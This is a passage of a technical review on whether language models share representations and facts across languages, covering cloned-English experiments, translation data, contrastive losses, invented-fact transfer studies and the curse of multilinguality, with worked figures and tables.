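A model that treated all copies as one language would have a slowdown of 1. A model that had plenty of capacity but learned each copy from scratch would have a slowdown of c, the number of copies, because each copy gets only 1/c of the text in every step.

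In the 41.9-million-parameter model with eight copies, the slowdown is 5.0 at a loss of 4.5 nats (a probability of about 1 in 90 for the right token). If the English-only model took 10,000 steps to reach that loss, the eight-copy model would take 50,000. By then it would have trained on five-eighths as many tokens from each copy as the English-only model had from English. Each token was therefore worth 8/5 = 1.6 tokens of English-only training, close to the token efficiency of about 1.7 that Schäfer and colleagues measured with ten equal clones.

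So the copies were not completely separate, at least at that point. But the model may not have matched any words between them. An induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences, works on every copy without any mapping between their words, and so would a head that attends to the preceding token. Some of the 1.6 could come from general mechanisms like these.

Later in training, the slowdown can stop having a finite value. For example, the two-copy model with 14.7 million parameters finished with a loss 0.154 nats higher than the English-only model's. It never reached the English-only model's lowest losses, so the slowdown can't be calculated at those losses. A slowdown of 5.0 therefore describes only one point in training.

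At several model sizes, Howe and Wingate found that the penalty in final loss grows with the number of copies, so the direction of the effect holds across their range. The size of the penalty is harder to compare, because many of the largest models also trained on translations between the copies. Penalties at 14.7 million and 1 billion parameters are comparable only if the number of copies and the proportion of translations are the same.

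### A shared solution that training does not find

Howe and Wingate showed in two ways that a shared arrangement was possible in networks this small, so impossibility does not explain why the models kept the copies separate.

In the first test, they changed only the starting values, giving each cloned token the same initial embedding as the original instead of an unrelated random one. With this change, 14.7-million-parameter models with two and eight copies stayed close to the English-only loss throughout training. So did two-copy models at three smaller sizes, the smallest with 100,000 parameters in its layers.

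For the second test, they took a 14.7-million-parameter model that had finished training on English alone and duplicated the entries in its vocabulary tables to create two, four or eight copies of English. They then trained it for another 20,000 steps, 2 percent of the original run. The loss jumped at first but returned to the English-only level within about 2,000 steps in all three cases.

Right after the duplication, the model cannot tell the copies apart, so it divides each word's probability equally among its c versions. This makes the loss jump by ln c, which is 0.69 nats for two copies and 2.08 for eight. The extra loss disappears once the model learns to predict words from the same copy as the preceding text.

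One set of layers is therefore enough for all eight copies, but a model trained from random starting values doesn't learn to share one set among them, even after a very long run. Under Dufter and Schütze's hypothesis, scarce capacity should have led the model to do so, but it did not.

A larger network could also hold the shared solution, so that part of the finding should carry over to any size. Whether training finds that solution may well depend on the model's size and the training settings. Howe and Wingate's learning rate could have kept the models close to their starting arrangement, although the models with copied embeddings learned well at the same rate.

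### Translations and the threshold

Howe and Wingate next added translation pairs to the training data to give the models direct evidence that the copies correspond. In each pair, the same passage appears in one copy and then in another, after a special token that marks a translation. They varied the share of these pairs in the data from 0 to 75 percent.

The models learned to translate almost perfectly in every condition. But without other help, the pairs lowered the loss on ordinary text only when there were eight copies and the pairs made up at least half the data. Howe and Wingate found that the next lower share they tried, 25 percent, was not enough.

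A model can translate perfectly between a language and its clone without merging them. It only has to look back at the matching position in the first passage and output that token's counterpart. This doesn't require using what it has learned from one copy to predict new text in the other.

The threshold appeared again in models of about 1 billion parameters. If the pairs worked only when a model was very short of capacity, a network with 147 times as many parameters in its layers should have needed many more copies before the pairs helped. But the large model also had far less text per parameter, which could also have encouraged sharing. The threshold is therefore not limited to tiny models, but this result doesn't establish its cause.

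### Weight decay and a direct reward for matching

Weight decay shrinks every parameter a little at each training step, so a parameter moves toward zero unless it helps reduce the loss. In principle, this makes duplicates harder to keep. Howe and Wingate used no weight decay in their main runs but tested four strengths, from 0.01 to 0.2, in the 14.7-million-parameter model.

With eight copies, weight decay increased the benefit of translation pairs where they already helped. With six copies, the pairs helped only when they made up 75 percent of the data and the weight decay strength was at least 0.1. With five copies, they did not help at any combination of data share and weight decay strength.

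Their last remedy rewards the model directly for representing the copies alike. It adds a contrastive loss, computed from 32 passages that each appear in two copies. For each passage, the program averages the model's internal states at layer 4 and compares the result with the averages for all 32 passages in the other copy:

contrastive loss = −ln [ exp(s_match / 0.1) / Σ exp(s_k / 0.1) ]

Here s_match is the cosine similarity to the passage's true counterpart, and the sum runs over all 32 candidates. If every similarity is the same, the loss is ln 32, or 3.47. If the true counterpart has a similarity of 0.9 and the other 31 have 0.5, the loss falls to 0.45. The loss rewards making the true pair more similar than the rest, so making all the model's states alike doesn't help.

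The effect of the contrastive loss again depended on the number of copies. It removed 83 to 84 percent of the penalty with six and eight copies, 26 percent with four, and none with two.

However, the failure with two copies depended partly on the settings. Changing the weight of the contrastive loss made little difference, but comparing more passages at a time reduced the penalty from 0.154 nats to 0.126 with 128 passages and to 0.088 with 512, which is 43 percent lower. (The figure caption still includes a note that earlier data put this at 58 percent.) Howe and Wingate describe a phase transition, where a remedy suddenly starts to work above a certain number of copies. The transition may be more gradual than the standard setting suggests, at least for the contrastive loss.

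They don't identify a common cause for these patterns. One possibility is that more copies leave less text and capacity for each, so matching them helps more. They also don't know whether the contrastive loss works in larger models, because they only had enough computing power to test it at one size.

### Parallel text in English and Finnish

Translations between copies of English are perfect, and few real languages have enough translated text to fill half of a training set. *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations* (Leino and Tiedemann, 2026) tested more realistic amounts. Leino and Tiedemann trained four models with 1.4 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens each, 80 percent English and 20 percent Finnish. Translated sentence pairs made up 0, 1, 2 or 5 percent of the text. The models had about 141 training tokens per parameter, close to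 the 133 for Howe and Wingate's largest English-only model.

The 5 percent model was trained on 10 billion tokens of paired text. To keep the subject matter similar, Leino and Tiedemann took 5 percent of every model's training text, including that of the model trained without pairs, from the same translation collections. They presented the pairs in 60 formats so that the models would not just learn one template.

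The share of pairs made almost no difference in the finished models. One test, projection weighted canonical correlation analysis, looks for linear transformations that make two sets of internal states correlate as strongly as possible. Its score for English sentences and their Finnish translations peaked at about 0.7 in all four models, well above the scores for an untrained model and for mismatched sentences.

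Cosine similarity was less useful. In the middle layers it was high for both translations and random pairs of sentences, and translations scored higher than random pairs even in the untrained model.

Leino and Tiedemann also counted the neurons whose activity clearly identified the language. By one threshold, the model without pairs had 496 neurons specific to Finnish, while the models with 1, 2 and 5 percent pairs had 423, 398 and 437. Pairs seem to reduce the number slightly, but adding more did not consistently reduce it further. The count rose in all four models for most of training, so it may not be a good measure of sharing.

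They found one early effect, in a test that pushed the models to continue an English story in Finnish by adding a fixed list of values to their internal states. During the first 20,000 steps, or roughly 42 billion tokens, the 5 percent model kept to the story best and the model without translation pairs did worst. Translations may therefore speed up sharing that would happen anyway.

This resembles Howe and Wingate's finding that translation pairs did nothing for models with two copies of English, but the explanations differ. The pairs were not enough to make the cloned models share representations, whereas they seem to have been unnecessary in the English-Finnish models. English and Finnish have names, digits and some word fragments in common, and Leino and Tiedemann suspect that ordinary web text also contains some translations. They raise limited capacity as another possible reason for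 sharing.

The two studies also used different measures. Howe and Wingate measured how much a second language increases loss, while the other study used canonical correlation, which can be high even when a model stores two languages separately, provided the two stores have a similar structure. In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) compared models that had each learned only one language and shared no parameters. They found that a single rotation, fitted on translated sentences, could map one model's internal states to another's. The match improved with model size and the amount of data, so a higher alignment score in larger models does not by itself show that they share more between languages.

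Leino and Tiedemann have better evidence that their models use some of the same components for both languages. In the middle layers, up to about 60 percent of neurons carried almost no information about the language, and the models' internal states for English and Finnish sentences overlapped heavily when plotted along the two directions in which they varied most. Neither result would be likely if the two languages occupied separate parts of the network. However, they tested only one pair of languages and leave open whether larger models or shares of 20 or 50 percent would behave differently.

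*How to Use Parallel Data for Multilingual Pretraining* (2026) found a problem closer to the one in the cloned models. Joining each document to its translation made models better at using information across languages but did not consistently improve their general language understanding. The paper attributes this to a mismatch between training on bilingual text and testing on text in one language. A two-stage approach consistently outperformed standard training with the same budget, so how translations are presented in training may matter as much as how many there are.

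### English and Chinese

Howe and Wingate also tested real languages, using English and Chinese Wikipedia. They trained three versions of each model: one on English alone, one on both languages with a common vocabulary, and one on both with entirely separate vocabularies. They reasoned that separate vocabularies remove any help from shared tokens, so if the model with a common vocabulary does no better than the one with separate vocabularies, it probably isn't sharing much between the languages.

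At all four sizes, from 87 million to 620 million parameters, the two bilingual versions had nearly the same loss, and both learned English more slowly than the English-only version. The small difference between the bilingual versions shrank quickly during training. Howe and Wingate conclude that small models learn the two languages almost entirely separately, at least early in training.

A small difference between common and separate vocabularies doesn't show whether a model shares its layers across languages, because a model with separate vocabularies can still share them. K and colleagues' models, for example, transferred well between languages that had no word fragments in common. English and Chinese also share few tokens even in a common vocabulary, apart from names, digits and punctuation.

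The slower learning is better evidence of a disadvantage, but harder to interpret across sizes. The Qwen3 vocabulary is large, so the tables take up roughly 77 million of the smallest model's 87 million parameters and about half of the largest model's. The layers therefore grew about 30-fold from the smallest model to the largest while the total grew only sevenfold, and the amount of text stayed the same. In the 620-million-parameter model, the gap to the English-only model was still closing when training ended, so a longer run might have reduced it considerably.

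### Two formats for the same facts

Compartmentalization can also occur within one language. Howe and Wingate invented 15,000 people with attributes such as birthplace and employer, and presented the facts in two formats, short biographies and single questions with answers. They trained 35-million-parameter models for 45,000 steps, with three random seeds per condition, and tested whether the models could complete the biographies.

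| Training text | Facts recalled in biographies |
| --- | --- |
| Biographies only | 83.8% |
| Both formats, separate vocabularies | 51.5% |
| Both formats, common vocabulary | 18.8% |

If a model stored each fact once and used it in both formats, adding the questions should have done little harm, but recall collapsed. All the models trained on questions answered nearly all of them correctly, so the facts were in the network, but the model could not use them to complete a biography.

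Separate vocabularies did much better here than a shared one, although they were meant to be the worst case. Howe and Wingate suggest that the formats compete for capacity, that the less ambiguous question format gets more of it, and that separate vocabularies partly protect the biographies. A second vocabulary also adds parameters to the embedding tables, and these may have stored some of the facts.

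The size of this effect depends on the number of people, which Howe and Wingate set at 15,000 so that a model of this size would struggle to memorize them all. A much larger model would have room to store the same people twice, and recall might hardly drop. It could drop again with enough additional people, so these percentages can't be applied to a larger model without also comparing how much it has to store. Other researchers have taught invented facts to bilingual models of up to 7 billion parameters.

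### What the computing budget bought

Howe and Wingate spent most of their processor time, about 1,800 days, on the translation experiment at about 1 billion parameters. Assuming 10¹⁴ operations per second, the 6ND rule gives 90 to 126 days on one processor for a single run at that size, depending on the number of copies. The experiment therefore amounts to perhaps 14 to 20 runs. An English-only run with 14.7 million parameters takes a little over a day.

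The budget went into checking whether one threshold recurs at a second scale, evidence that small-model research usually lacks, so nearly all the other results come from single runs. This matters most for the contrastive loss with two copies, where most settings differ by about 0.01 nats.

The larger English-Chinese models were undertrained because computing power was limited. By the same rule, training the 620-million-parameter model on 20 tokens per parameter would take about five processor-days for each version, or somewhat more in practice, and about eight times as much text as was used.

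## Invented facts taught to bilingual models of 360 million and 7 billion parameters

Howe and Wingate tested recall of invented facts in models with little spare capacity. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, used fewer facts and much larger models. They inserted 2,048 invented facts into the training text of bilingual models with 360 million and 7 billion parameters, and measured how much training on a fact in one language helped a model answer questions about it in the other. It helped very little at either size, even when the two languages were clones of English.

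### Counting how often a model reads a fact

Researchers can't easily count how often a real fact appears in each language of a web-sized training text, but they can control how often an invented one does. Gaber and colleagues invented facts such as "Arqous is a spice made from celery stalks." They had a language model write 200 to 300 short texts, such as advertisements and forum replies, about each fact in every language, along with five four-choice questions that never appeared in training. They spelled names in each language's own script so that a name's tokens could not link English to Arabic.

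They divided the facts into 16 groups of 128, each with a different combination of 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 exposures in each language. An exposure is one short text about the fact. A model might be trained on 1,000 Arabic texts about Arqous and no English ones, then be tested with English questions about it.

Half of the ordinary training text was English and half Arabic. The Arabic half was a machine translation of English web pages, but no page appeared in both halves. The smaller model trained on 7.2 billion tokens and the larger one on 140 billion, about 20 tokens per parameter each, so parameters and data grew together. A run took 24 processor-hours for the smaller model and 12,000 to 15,000 for the larger. Most of the variations were run only at 360 million parameters.

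### From two slopes to one score

For each trained model, Gaber and colleagues fitted a regression to its accuracy on all the facts. For questions in English it has this form:

English accuracy = a + b₁ × (English exposures) + b₂ × (Arabic exposures)

The slope b₁ is what one native exposure adds to accuracy, and b₂ is what one foreign exposure adds. The cross-lingual equivalence score is the second as a percentage of the first:

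score = 100 × b₂ / b₁

A score of 100 means that training on a fact in Arabic helps the model answer English questions as much as training on it in English does, and a score of 0 means it doesn't help at all. The published score averages the Arabic-to-English and English-to-Arabic results.

In the 360-million-parameter model, b₁ was 0.000490 and b₂ was 0.00000312, with accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1. A thousand English exposures therefore added 49 percentage points to English accuracy, while a thousand Arabic exposures added 0.3 points. The score is 100 × 0.00000312 / 0.000490 = 0.64 percent. Averaging it with the score for the other direction gives 0.9 percent.

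Gaber and colleagues also trained models on Arabic written in English tokens. A program replaced each Arabic word with an English translation from a dictionary of 11 million entries and kept the Arabic word order, so a sentence meaning "The small boy used a dictionary" became "used the boy the small dictionary". When several Arabic words shared a translation, the program added a number, as in "dog1", to make the process reversible. The dictionary covered 99.7 percent of the words in running text, and the program spelled out the rest in Latin letters.

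| Languages | 360 million parameters | 7 billion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English and Arabic | 0.9% | 5.9% |
| English and Arabic in English tokens | 12.6% | 12.5% |
| Two clones of English | −2.6% | −1.5% |
| English and Russian | 1.9% | not tested |
| English and Russian in English tokens | 23.3% | not tested |

The mapping raised the score at both sizes, even though mapped Arabic uses about 30 percent more tokens, so the models were trained on fewer Arabic documents. It also improved the prediction of ordinary English text, but less so in the larger model. Perplexity fell from 19.53 to 18.74 in the smaller model and from 8.45 to 8.39 in the larger one, which are gains of 0.041 and 0.007 nats.

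### Negative scores and the difference between sizes

Taken literally, a negative score would mean that reading a fact in one clone made the model worse at answering questions about it in the other. Gaber and colleagues attribute the negative values to noise. When the true benefit is close to zero, differences in the difficulty of the facts and questions can make the estimate of b₂ negative. In a second set of facts about people with common names, the clones scored −8.3 percent. Accuracy on those facts could not rise as much, so b₁ was smaller and the same error in b₂ had a larger effect on the ratio.

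To estimate the noise, Gaber and colleagues repeatedly drew new samples from their facts and recalculated the scores. The 95 percent interval for English and Arabic at 360 million parameters runs from −5.5 to 7.4 percent, which includes the 7-billion-parameter model's score of 5.9. They write that larger size weakens the separation between languages, but they warn against reading meaning into differences of a few points and report no test of the difference between sizes. They trained each model only once, so their intervals leave out the variation between training runs.

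The gain from the mapping is more certain. It was 11.7 points (interval 7.5 to 16.1) at 360 million parameters and 6.6 points (interval 1.8 to 11.4) at 7 billion.

A further problem is that accuracy doesn't rise in a straight line. In a 360-million-parameter model trained on English alone, it went from 34 percent with no exposures to 96 percent at the top of the range, and most of the rise came in the first 300 exposures. Gaber and colleagues therefore tried a second regression that follows the curve:

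English accuracy = a × log(English exposures + w × Arabic exposures + 1) + b

Here w is the fraction of an English exposure that one Arabic exposure is worth. This version fits the data better and gives much lower scores. w is 0.15 percent in the smaller model and 0.09 percent in the larger one, so the apparent improvement with size disappears. With the mapping, w is 0.49 percent in the smaller model and 0.28 percent in the larger one.

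The two versions conflict less than they seem to. At 0.49 percent, 1,000 Arabic exposures have about the same effect as five English ones. Five English exposures help a lot with a fact the model has never read in English, but hardly at all with one it has read 100 times. A straight line fitted across all 16 groups averages over these cases. If the curve were exactly right, the line would give a score of about 11 percent, close to the published 12.6 percent.

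Gaber and colleagues prefer the straight line because the three fitted values in the curved version can compensate for one another, which leaves w poorly determined. But the straight line can distort comparisons between model sizes. If a large model is already near its maximum accuracy after 100 English exposures, the next 900 add little, so b₁ shrinks and the same small benefit from Arabic becomes a larger share of it. Dividing by b₁ cancels out general learning ability exactly only if accuracy rises in a straight line. Under both versions, though, the mapping helps at each size, and without it English and Arabic stay far below full sharing.

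### How much two clones have to share

The clones scored close to zero at both model sizes, even though they had the same grammar. Giving both clones the same ordinary text did not help the smaller model. Separate tokens alone were therefore enough to prevent facts from transferring between the clones. The clones' embedding tables also had a similar overall structure, but this did not produce transfer.

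Gaber and colleagues then tied part of each embedding. In the smaller model, each token's embedding has 960 values. With 20 percent tied, a token and its counterpart share the first 192 values throughout training, and the other 768 can differ.

| Share of each embedding tied | Two clones of English | English and Arabic in English tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | −2.6% | not tested |
| 20% | 8.6% | 1.0% |
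| 50% | 82.7% | 1.7% |
| 90% | 95.8% | 9.6% |
| 99% | 99.1% | 10.5% |
| 100% | 100% by definition | 12.6% |

The clones' score jumps between 20 and 50 percent. The score for Arabic rises later, between 50 and 90 percent, and ends much lower. So even in a model of the same size, the clones' threshold would have been a poor guide to how much English and Arabic need to share.

Sharing a few tokens completely worked better for the clones than sharing all of them partially. When they shared the most frequent 2 percent of the vocabulary, which makes up half of the running text, the score was 59.9 percent. But this did not work for Arabic either. The clones scored 51.7 percent with one set of shared tokens that made up 8 percent of the vocabulary. When Gaber and colleagues merged the same English tokens with their Arabic translations, the score was 1.6 percent. The shared tokens covered less of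 the Arabic text, 35 percent against 47, but that difference seems too small to explain the result.

Gaber and colleagues also tried giving each token and its clone the same initial embedding, without tying them afterwards. Howe and Wingate found that this initialization kept the loss close to that of a model trained on English alone. In Gaber and colleagues' experiment, it gave a score of 78.6 percent, about 20 points below the score with nearly complete tying. The embeddings moved apart during training, but their average similarity was still 0.94 at the end. Gaber and colleagues conclude that training works against the match, but "drift" seems a better description.

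### Shared tokens with the wrong meanings

Mapping Arabic into English tokens makes the two languages share tokens and gives those tokens roughly the same meanings in both. Three controls, all at 360 million parameters, separate the effects of these two changes.

| Control | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Arabic words replaced by correct translations | 12.6% |
| Arabic words replaced through a shuffled dictionary | 3.0% |
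| Arabic spelled in Latin letters, without translation | −0.3% |
| Two clones using one set of tokens, with meanings shuffled in the second | −2.6% |

Shuffling the Russian dictionary likewise lowered the score from 23.3 to 3.6 percent. Sharing tokens between languages therefore achieves almost nothing if the tokens don't also share meanings. In Blum and colleagues' account, models store facts separately when a language is easy to recognize. A shuffled dictionary hides the language of individual tokens about as well as a correct one, so hiding the language is not enough to make models share facts between languages.

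These controls are good evidence that separate tokens are one cause of the failure. The results for real languages don't fully support the paper's stronger claim, that separate tokens control whether knowledge transfers at all. Even the correct mapping left nearly nine-tenths of the value of an Arabic exposure unused. Gaber and colleagues suggest that flaws in the dictionary and remaining differences between the languages may account for the rest. The mapping also supplies a dictionary made by a 32-billion-parameter model, information that a model would have to learn for itself in ordinary training.

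Two remedies that don't merge the vocabularies failed on English and Arabic. When random words were swapped for their translations during training, the clones scored 71.8 percent, but English and Arabic never scored above 2.2 percent. A contrastive loss like Howe and Wingate's reached 2.5 percent at best on English and Arabic. Howe and Wingate had also found no benefit with two copies of English at their standard setting, so results from the larger model are no reason to expect more from this remedy. However, Gaber and colleagues applied the contrastive loss to passages that matched only roughly, because they paired them by their relative position in translated documents.

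### Do larger models share more facts?

An earlier experiment suggests the opposite. *PREALIGN* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) taught models invented facts in English and tested them on those facts in Chinese, German, Arabic and Russian. Each question had one correct statement and three wrong ones, so guessing would score 25 percent. The paper compared ordinary training with PreAlign, which first trains a model to represent translated words alike, then replaces 5 percent of the input words with translations as training continues. The table gives the average over the four languages.

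| Parameters | Ordinary training | PreAlign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 150 million | 26% | 54% |
| 400 million | 38% | 65% |
| 1.3 billion | 47% | 73% |

With ordinary training, the smallest model did no better than guessing and the largest did much better. Li and colleagues conclude that languages become aligned on their own only in larger models.

Their results on clones agree much better with Gaber and colleagues' findings. After ordinary training, their 150-million-parameter model got 26.5 percent of the facts right in cloned English. But the same model did well on XNLI, the sentence-comparison task that K and colleagues used, scoring 79.8 percent in English and 74.9 percent in the clone after learning the task in English. A model can therefore transfer a skill to another language without transferring facts, which helps explain why K and colleagues found good transfer between languages with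 no shared tokens. PreAlign raised the clone's score on facts to 90.3 percent, and starting with matched representations alone raised it to 85.7 percent.

Gaber and colleagues attribute the disagreement over size to the measure. Li and colleagues report absolute accuracy, which can improve just because larger models learn everything better. In this invented example, two models read a set of facts only in English and then answer four-choice questions in both languages:

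| | English accuracy | Arabic accuracy | Gain over guessing, English | Gain over guessing, Arabic | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small model | 45% | 27% | 20 points | 2 points | 10% |
| Large model | 85% | 31% | 60 points | 6 points | 10% |

Both models gain a tenth as much in Arabic as in English, so the larger model's higher Arabic score doesn't show that it shares more between languages.

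This probably explains part of Li and colleagues' trend, but not all of it. Their 1.3-billion-parameter model scored about 22 points above guessing. Even if it knew every fact in English, a gain of 75 points, the ratio would still be 29 percent. The 150-million-parameter model gained about one point, so it would have the same ratio only if it had gained less than 4 points in English. It almost certainly learned more than that, because the PreAlign version of the same size, which also read the facts only in English, scored 29 points above guessing in the other languages.

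The wrong answers may have been too easy for the larger models to rule out. Li and colleagues made them by inserting random named entities, and a better model may reject some of these as implausible without having learned the fact. Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) found in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* that random wrong answers make transfer look much better than closely matched ones do. Gaber and colleagues' regression avoids this problem because it compares facts with different numbers of exposures, so the constant a accounts for any general ability to guess.

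The training text differed too. Li and colleagues used 10 billion tokens of English and 100 million of each other language, about 1 percent each, whereas Gaber and colleagues used equal halves. Schäfer and colleagues had found that a rare clone gains more from a common one than equal clones gain from each other. Li and colleagues also kept the amount of text fixed, so tokens per parameter fell from about 70 in their smallest model to 8 in their largest. Settling the dispute would require measuring accuracy in English and the other languages on the same facts, at several model sizes and with both kinds of language mix.

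### Longer training and real facts

Gaber and colleagues stopped training at 20 tokens per parameter, and a longer run might have merged more, as it did in Riemenschneider and Frank's models. On the other hand, Howe and Wingate's clones stayed separate at thousands of tokens per parameter. No experiment has yet combined 7 billion parameters, counted exposures and a long run. (The paper also gives two different peak learning rates for each size, which makes an exact repeat harder.)

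The facts were simple too, each linking one name to one attribute. The questions don't test inferences from those facts, such as concluding that Arqous might suit soup after reading that it comes from celery. The experiments used only two languages at a time, so they don't show how many languages could use English tokens before their words start to interfere.

Oji and colleagues studied part of the same question using real facts. They started from an English model with 572 million parameters and continued its training on 60.5 billion tokens of Persian, mixed with some English to limit forgetting. The model's whole training came to about 450 tokens per parameter. They removed real facts from the Persian text rather than adding invented ones. Their test set has 500 facts, such as where Albert Einstein died.

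Removing only the sentences that contained both Einstein and Princeton left too many clues, so in the strictest version the researchers removed every Persian sentence that mentioned Einstein. A correct answer in Persian would then have to come mainly from the English text. Most of the facts the model knew in English did not transfer to Persian. Facts about Persian subjects, which are much rarer in English text, hardly transferred. This result supports Gaber and colleagues' findings using a different method and a longer run, although the model learned the two languages largely in sequence instead of together.

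### Recall across languages in deployed models

Researchers can't choose what a deployed model was trained on, so they look for facts that probably appeared in its training data in only one language. In *ECLeKTic*, Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025) wrote 384 questions from Wikipedia articles that existed in just one of 12 languages, then translated each question into the other 11. One question is who usually dubs Brad Pitt in German films, which German speakers are much more likely to write about than anyone else.

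They report two measures. Overall success is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly in both the source language and the test language. The transfer score covers only the questions the model answers correctly in the source language, and is the share of these that it also answers correctly in the test language.

| Model | Overall success | Transfer score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 41.6% | 65.0% |
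| GPT-4o | 38.8% | 67.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8.7% | 40.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.8% | 23.5% |
| Olmo 2 7B | 1.6% | 17.2% |

The averages include the source language, where transfer is perfect by definition, so a model with no transfer would score about 8 percent.

Goldman and colleagues also tested seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 to 73 billion parameters. Overall success rose with size throughout. The transfer score rose quickly up to 14 billion parameters, but a further fivefold increase added only about 7 points. Most of the later improvement in overall success came about because the larger models had learned more facts in the source language, much as in the invented example above. But the early rise in the transfer score suggests that size does affect sharing between real languages.

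The transfer score of Gemini 2.0 Flash rose from 62.3 to 70.0 percent when the prompt named the source language, and to 75.8 percent with the title of the original article. The model had evidently learned some of the facts that it failed to retrieve without these cues.

Newer models that reason before answering still have trouble using facts learned in one script to answer questions in another. *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts* (Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn, 2026) tested five open models, the largest with 235 billion parameters, on ECLeKTic and a similar test. After adjustment for the model, the source language and how well each model understood the language of the question, accuracy was 12 to 13 points higher when the question used the same script as the source language. Sharing a language family made no significant difference.

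This fits Gaber and colleagues' explanation, since languages with different scripts share few tokens. But spelling Arabic in Latin letters did not help their model, so a shared script probably helps mainly when it gives names and related words the same tokens. Bandarkar and colleagues tested the role of names by starting the models' reasoning with the question's key name in its original language. In the three models they report, this added an average of 2.1 points across scripts and 0.5 points within the same script. Failure to match names therefore seems to explain a small part of the gap.

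None of these tests of finished models can isolate the effect of separate tokens. A missing Wikipedia article doesn't prove that a model never read the fact in that language, and Bandarkar and colleagues acknowledge that rare names may be harder to translate correctly into another script. The testers also can't retrain the models with a merged vocabulary. *LiveCLKTBench* (2025) gives researchers more control over exposure by training open models further on documents in one language and then testing them on the content in other languages. This measures how a finished model handles new facts, which may differ from how it stored facts while learning the languages.

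## The cost of adding real languages, measured in small models

Gaber and colleagues trained each of their models on two languages, but practical multilingual models learn dozens or hundreds. Most measurements of how much each added language hurts performance on the others come from models that now count as small. Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*, named this effect the curse of multilinguality while developing XLM-R, a Facebook model for 100 languages.

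### From 7 languages to 100

XLM-R learned to predict hidden tokens, as BERT did. Conneau and colleagues trained versions of a fixed size on 7, 15, 30, 60 and 100 languages to find out how many languages one model could handle. Each version had 12 layers, a vector of 768 values for each token, and a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens. Each had about 200 million parameters, more than half of them in the embedding table. They tested the models on XNLI, the sentence-comparison task.

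Going from 7 to 15 languages raised accuracy, especially in Swahili and Urdu, which had little text. Beyond 15, accuracy fell in all the languages tested. Average accuracy was 71.8 percent with 7 languages and 67.7 percent with 100.

Conneau and colleagues thought this happened because more languages had to fit into the same number of parameters. They tested this by widening the model as they added languages. The parameter counts below are based on an approximation in their paper and the assumption that all parts of a layer widened in proportion.

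| Languages | Values per list | Parameters in the layers | Total parameters | XNLI accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 768 | 85 million | 200 million | 71.8% |
| 30 | 960 | 133 million | 277 million | level with 7 languages |
| 100 | 1,152 | 191 million | 364 million | still lower |

Adding about 56 percent more parameters to the layers made up for 23 extra languages, but more than doubling the layers' parameters did not make up for 93. Conneau and colleagues attributed the remaining gap to the vocabulary, which stayed at 150,000 tokens however many languages shared it. Another of their experiments supports this. With the total number of parameters held constant, increasing a 100-language model's vocabulary from 32,000 to 256,000 tokens raised accuracy by 2.8 points, even though it left fewer parameters for the layers.

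Some of the loss may also have come from too little training. Conneau and colleagues found that developers had stopped training earlier multilingual models too soon. Conneau's team trained one such model for longer, with a better implementation, and raised its accuracy from 71.3 percent to more than 75. That gain was almost as large as the drop in accuracy from 7 languages to 100.

"Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale" concluded that larger models could ease the curse of multilinguality, but that it would still matter to anyone with a modest computing budget. XLM-R, the paper's final model, had 550 million parameters. It averaged 91.8 on a set of English tasks, one point below RoBERTa, which was trained only on English.

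### Ten thousand models of up to 45 million parameters

In the XLM-R experiments, an added language could hurt the others in several ways at once. It used parameters and vocabulary entries, and if training length stayed the same, it also took training time from the other languages. Chang, Arnett and colleagues separated these effects in *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?* (2023; conference version 2024).

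They tested each model on one target language. That language had its own tokenizer, which was the same in every model tested on it, and the added languages used a separate tokenizer. Adding languages did not change the number of passes through the target-language text, so a model with more languages trained for longer but on no less of the target language.

Chang and colleagues trained 1,989 models on a single language and 8,454 on a target language plus ten others. They covered 252 target languages and used the GPT-2 design throughout. The multilingual models came in three sizes:

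| Total parameters | Layers | Values per list | Parameters in the layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8.7 million | 2 | 128 | 0.4 million |
| 19.8 million | 4 | 256 | 3.1 million |
| 45.8 million | 4 | 512 | 12.6 million |

The amount of target-language text was 1 million, 10 million, 100 million or 1 billion tokens. All 252 languages had at least a million tokens, but only 28 had a billion. The added text totaled another 10 million, 100 million or 1 billion tokens, split equally among ten other languages.

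To vary similarity, Chang and colleagues added either the ten languages most like the target or the ten least like it, chosen from 48 languages with plenty of text. They scored similarity by averaging measures of grammatical similarity, geographic distance and the number of shared tokens. By this score, the four languages closest to English are Dutch, Swedish, Norwegian and German.

### Converting scores into amounts of text

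Chang and colleagues scored each model by the average log-probability it gave to unseen text, compared with that of a very small single-language model. These scores are hard to compare across model sizes, so they converted them into amounts of text, much as Schäfer and colleagues later did to calculate token efficiency. For each language and model size, they fitted a curve to the scores of the single-language models:

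score = c − a × x^(−b)

Here x is the base-10 logarithm of the number of training tokens, so it is 6 for a million and 9 for a billion, and a, b and c are fitted values. Solving for x gives the amount of single-language text that would produce a given score:

x = (a / (c − score))^(1/b)

Suppose a model trains on 1 million tokens of Yoruba plus text in ten other languages, and its score gives x = 6.124. A model trained only on Yoruba would need 10^6.124, or about 1.33 million, tokens to reach the same score, so adding the other languages helped as much as adding 33 percent more Yoruba text.

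To check the conversion, Chang and colleagues left out some single-language models and used the rest to estimate how much text those models were trained on. The typical error was about a factor of two, although these checks extrapolated the curves further than the actual results required. For the 85 languages with fewer than 10 million tokens, they took the shape of the curve from languages with more text. The percentages are therefore rough, but the direction of the effects is more certain because the statistical tests within each model size compared the scores directly.

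### Languages with little text and languages with a lot

Languages with 1 million tokens gained from the added text. At best, the gain was equivalent to 33 percent more text in the largest models and 12 percent more in the smallest. The largest models did best with 100 million tokens from similar languages. With a billion added tokens, their gain fell to about 22 percent, and 10 million added tokens had almost no effect at any model size. Dissimilar languages also helped by up to 22 percent.

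Similar grammar seemed to matter most. In the largest models, it accounted for 24.2 percent of the variation in scores, and adding geography and shared tokens to the analysis raised this only to 26.4 percent. This fits K and colleagues' finding that transfer does not depend on shared word fragments.

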